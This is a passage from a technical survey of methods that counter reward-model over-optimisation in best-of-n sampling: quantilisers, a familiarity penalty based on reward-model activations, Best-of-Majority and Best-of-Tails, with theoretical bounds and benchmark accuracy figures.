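so a larger n no longer increases the loss from errors. With M = 16, ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the last two terms add up to 0.0026. The corresponding error term for best-of-1,000 is 0.92. The quantiliser pays for this safety by ignoring differences within the top group. Even with a perfect reward model, a random answer from the top sixteenth beats an ordinary answer only about 97% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 would do so 99.9% of the time.

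Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism's loss in win rate can exceed the quantiliser's by any factor, even when each method has its best setting. Their paper is theoretical, so it does not show how often such problems occur. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where some over-optimisation at large n is acceptable, since M needs tuning, as n does.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

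A penalty on the coverage coefficient treats all equally rare answers with the same score alike, even if the reward model is accurate on some of them. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a separate penalty for each answer, based on how unfamiliar it looks. The method reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for visiting states where a network makes poor predictions. It works as follows:

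1. Take the reward model's internal activations at a chosen layer.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict these activations on ordinary answers from the language model.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared prediction error. The error should be large for answers unlike those in training.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

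Training the second network requires prompts but no human ratings. The researchers trained it on a 3-billion-parameter language model's answers to GSM8K problems, then tested the method with n, the number of candidates, as high as 512. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard tests other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

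| Task | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates by almost 10 percentage points on GSM8K and over 9 on BigBench-Hard. Some over-optimisation remained, since accuracy on GSM8K still ended 1.5 points below its peak. On the two unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave the best results.

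This last result suggests that the penalty does more than correct reward errors, and part of the improvement may come from choosing answers in the usual format. On one problem in *From Curiosity to Caution*, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from near the bottom to first place.

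Larger versions of the second network predicted the activations about twice as accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also predicted the activations of unfamiliar answers. The choice of activations mattered more than the network's size. When the researchers replaced the reward model's activations with those of a random network, accuracy at 512 candidates fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength.

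The paper also proves that the method beats best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear true values, by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log n). The proof needs strong assumptions about both networks. In practice, the penalty can reject a good answer for being unusual, and it does not help when the reward model overrates an ordinary-looking answer.

### Repeated answers and the spread of scores

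*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where a method can submit k answers and only the best one counts. It assumes a single best answer. The method discards answers that appear rarely among the n samples, then submits the k remaining answers with the highest scores.

Frequency is useful because a common answer can't have a large error without raising the average error. If a language model gives an answer at least one time in 16, at least a sixteenth of that answer's squared error counts towards e². With e² = 0.0001, the answer's error is then at most 0.04. Di and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, the regret is at most the reward model's error on the best answer plus √(C · e²/k), and that no method can improve on this. Submitting four answers instead of one halves the second term. The method relies on repeated answers, and a language model almost never writes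 the same essay twice, so it suits problems with short final answers, such as numbers.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the level of caution separately for each prompt, based on how the scores are distributed just below their maximum. It models the chance that a score lies within u of a maximum of 1 as u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.2, only one answer in 100,000 scores above 0.9, and with κ = 5, 63% do. The paper calls a large κ a heavy tail, but these scores are bounded, so the term does not mean what it does for power laws.

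A strong search can gain a lot when high scores are rare, and the theory of Hsu and colleagues then favours something close to best-of-n. If many answers already score near the maximum, a stronger search gains little, and the differences between the top scores may be mostly error. Their method estimates κ from the sampled scores and uses it to choose a penalty between KL and chi-squared. They report improvements over fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, with a range of language models and reward models. However, the estimate uses only learned scores, so a rare overrated answer affects it in the same way as a rare excellent answer with the same score.
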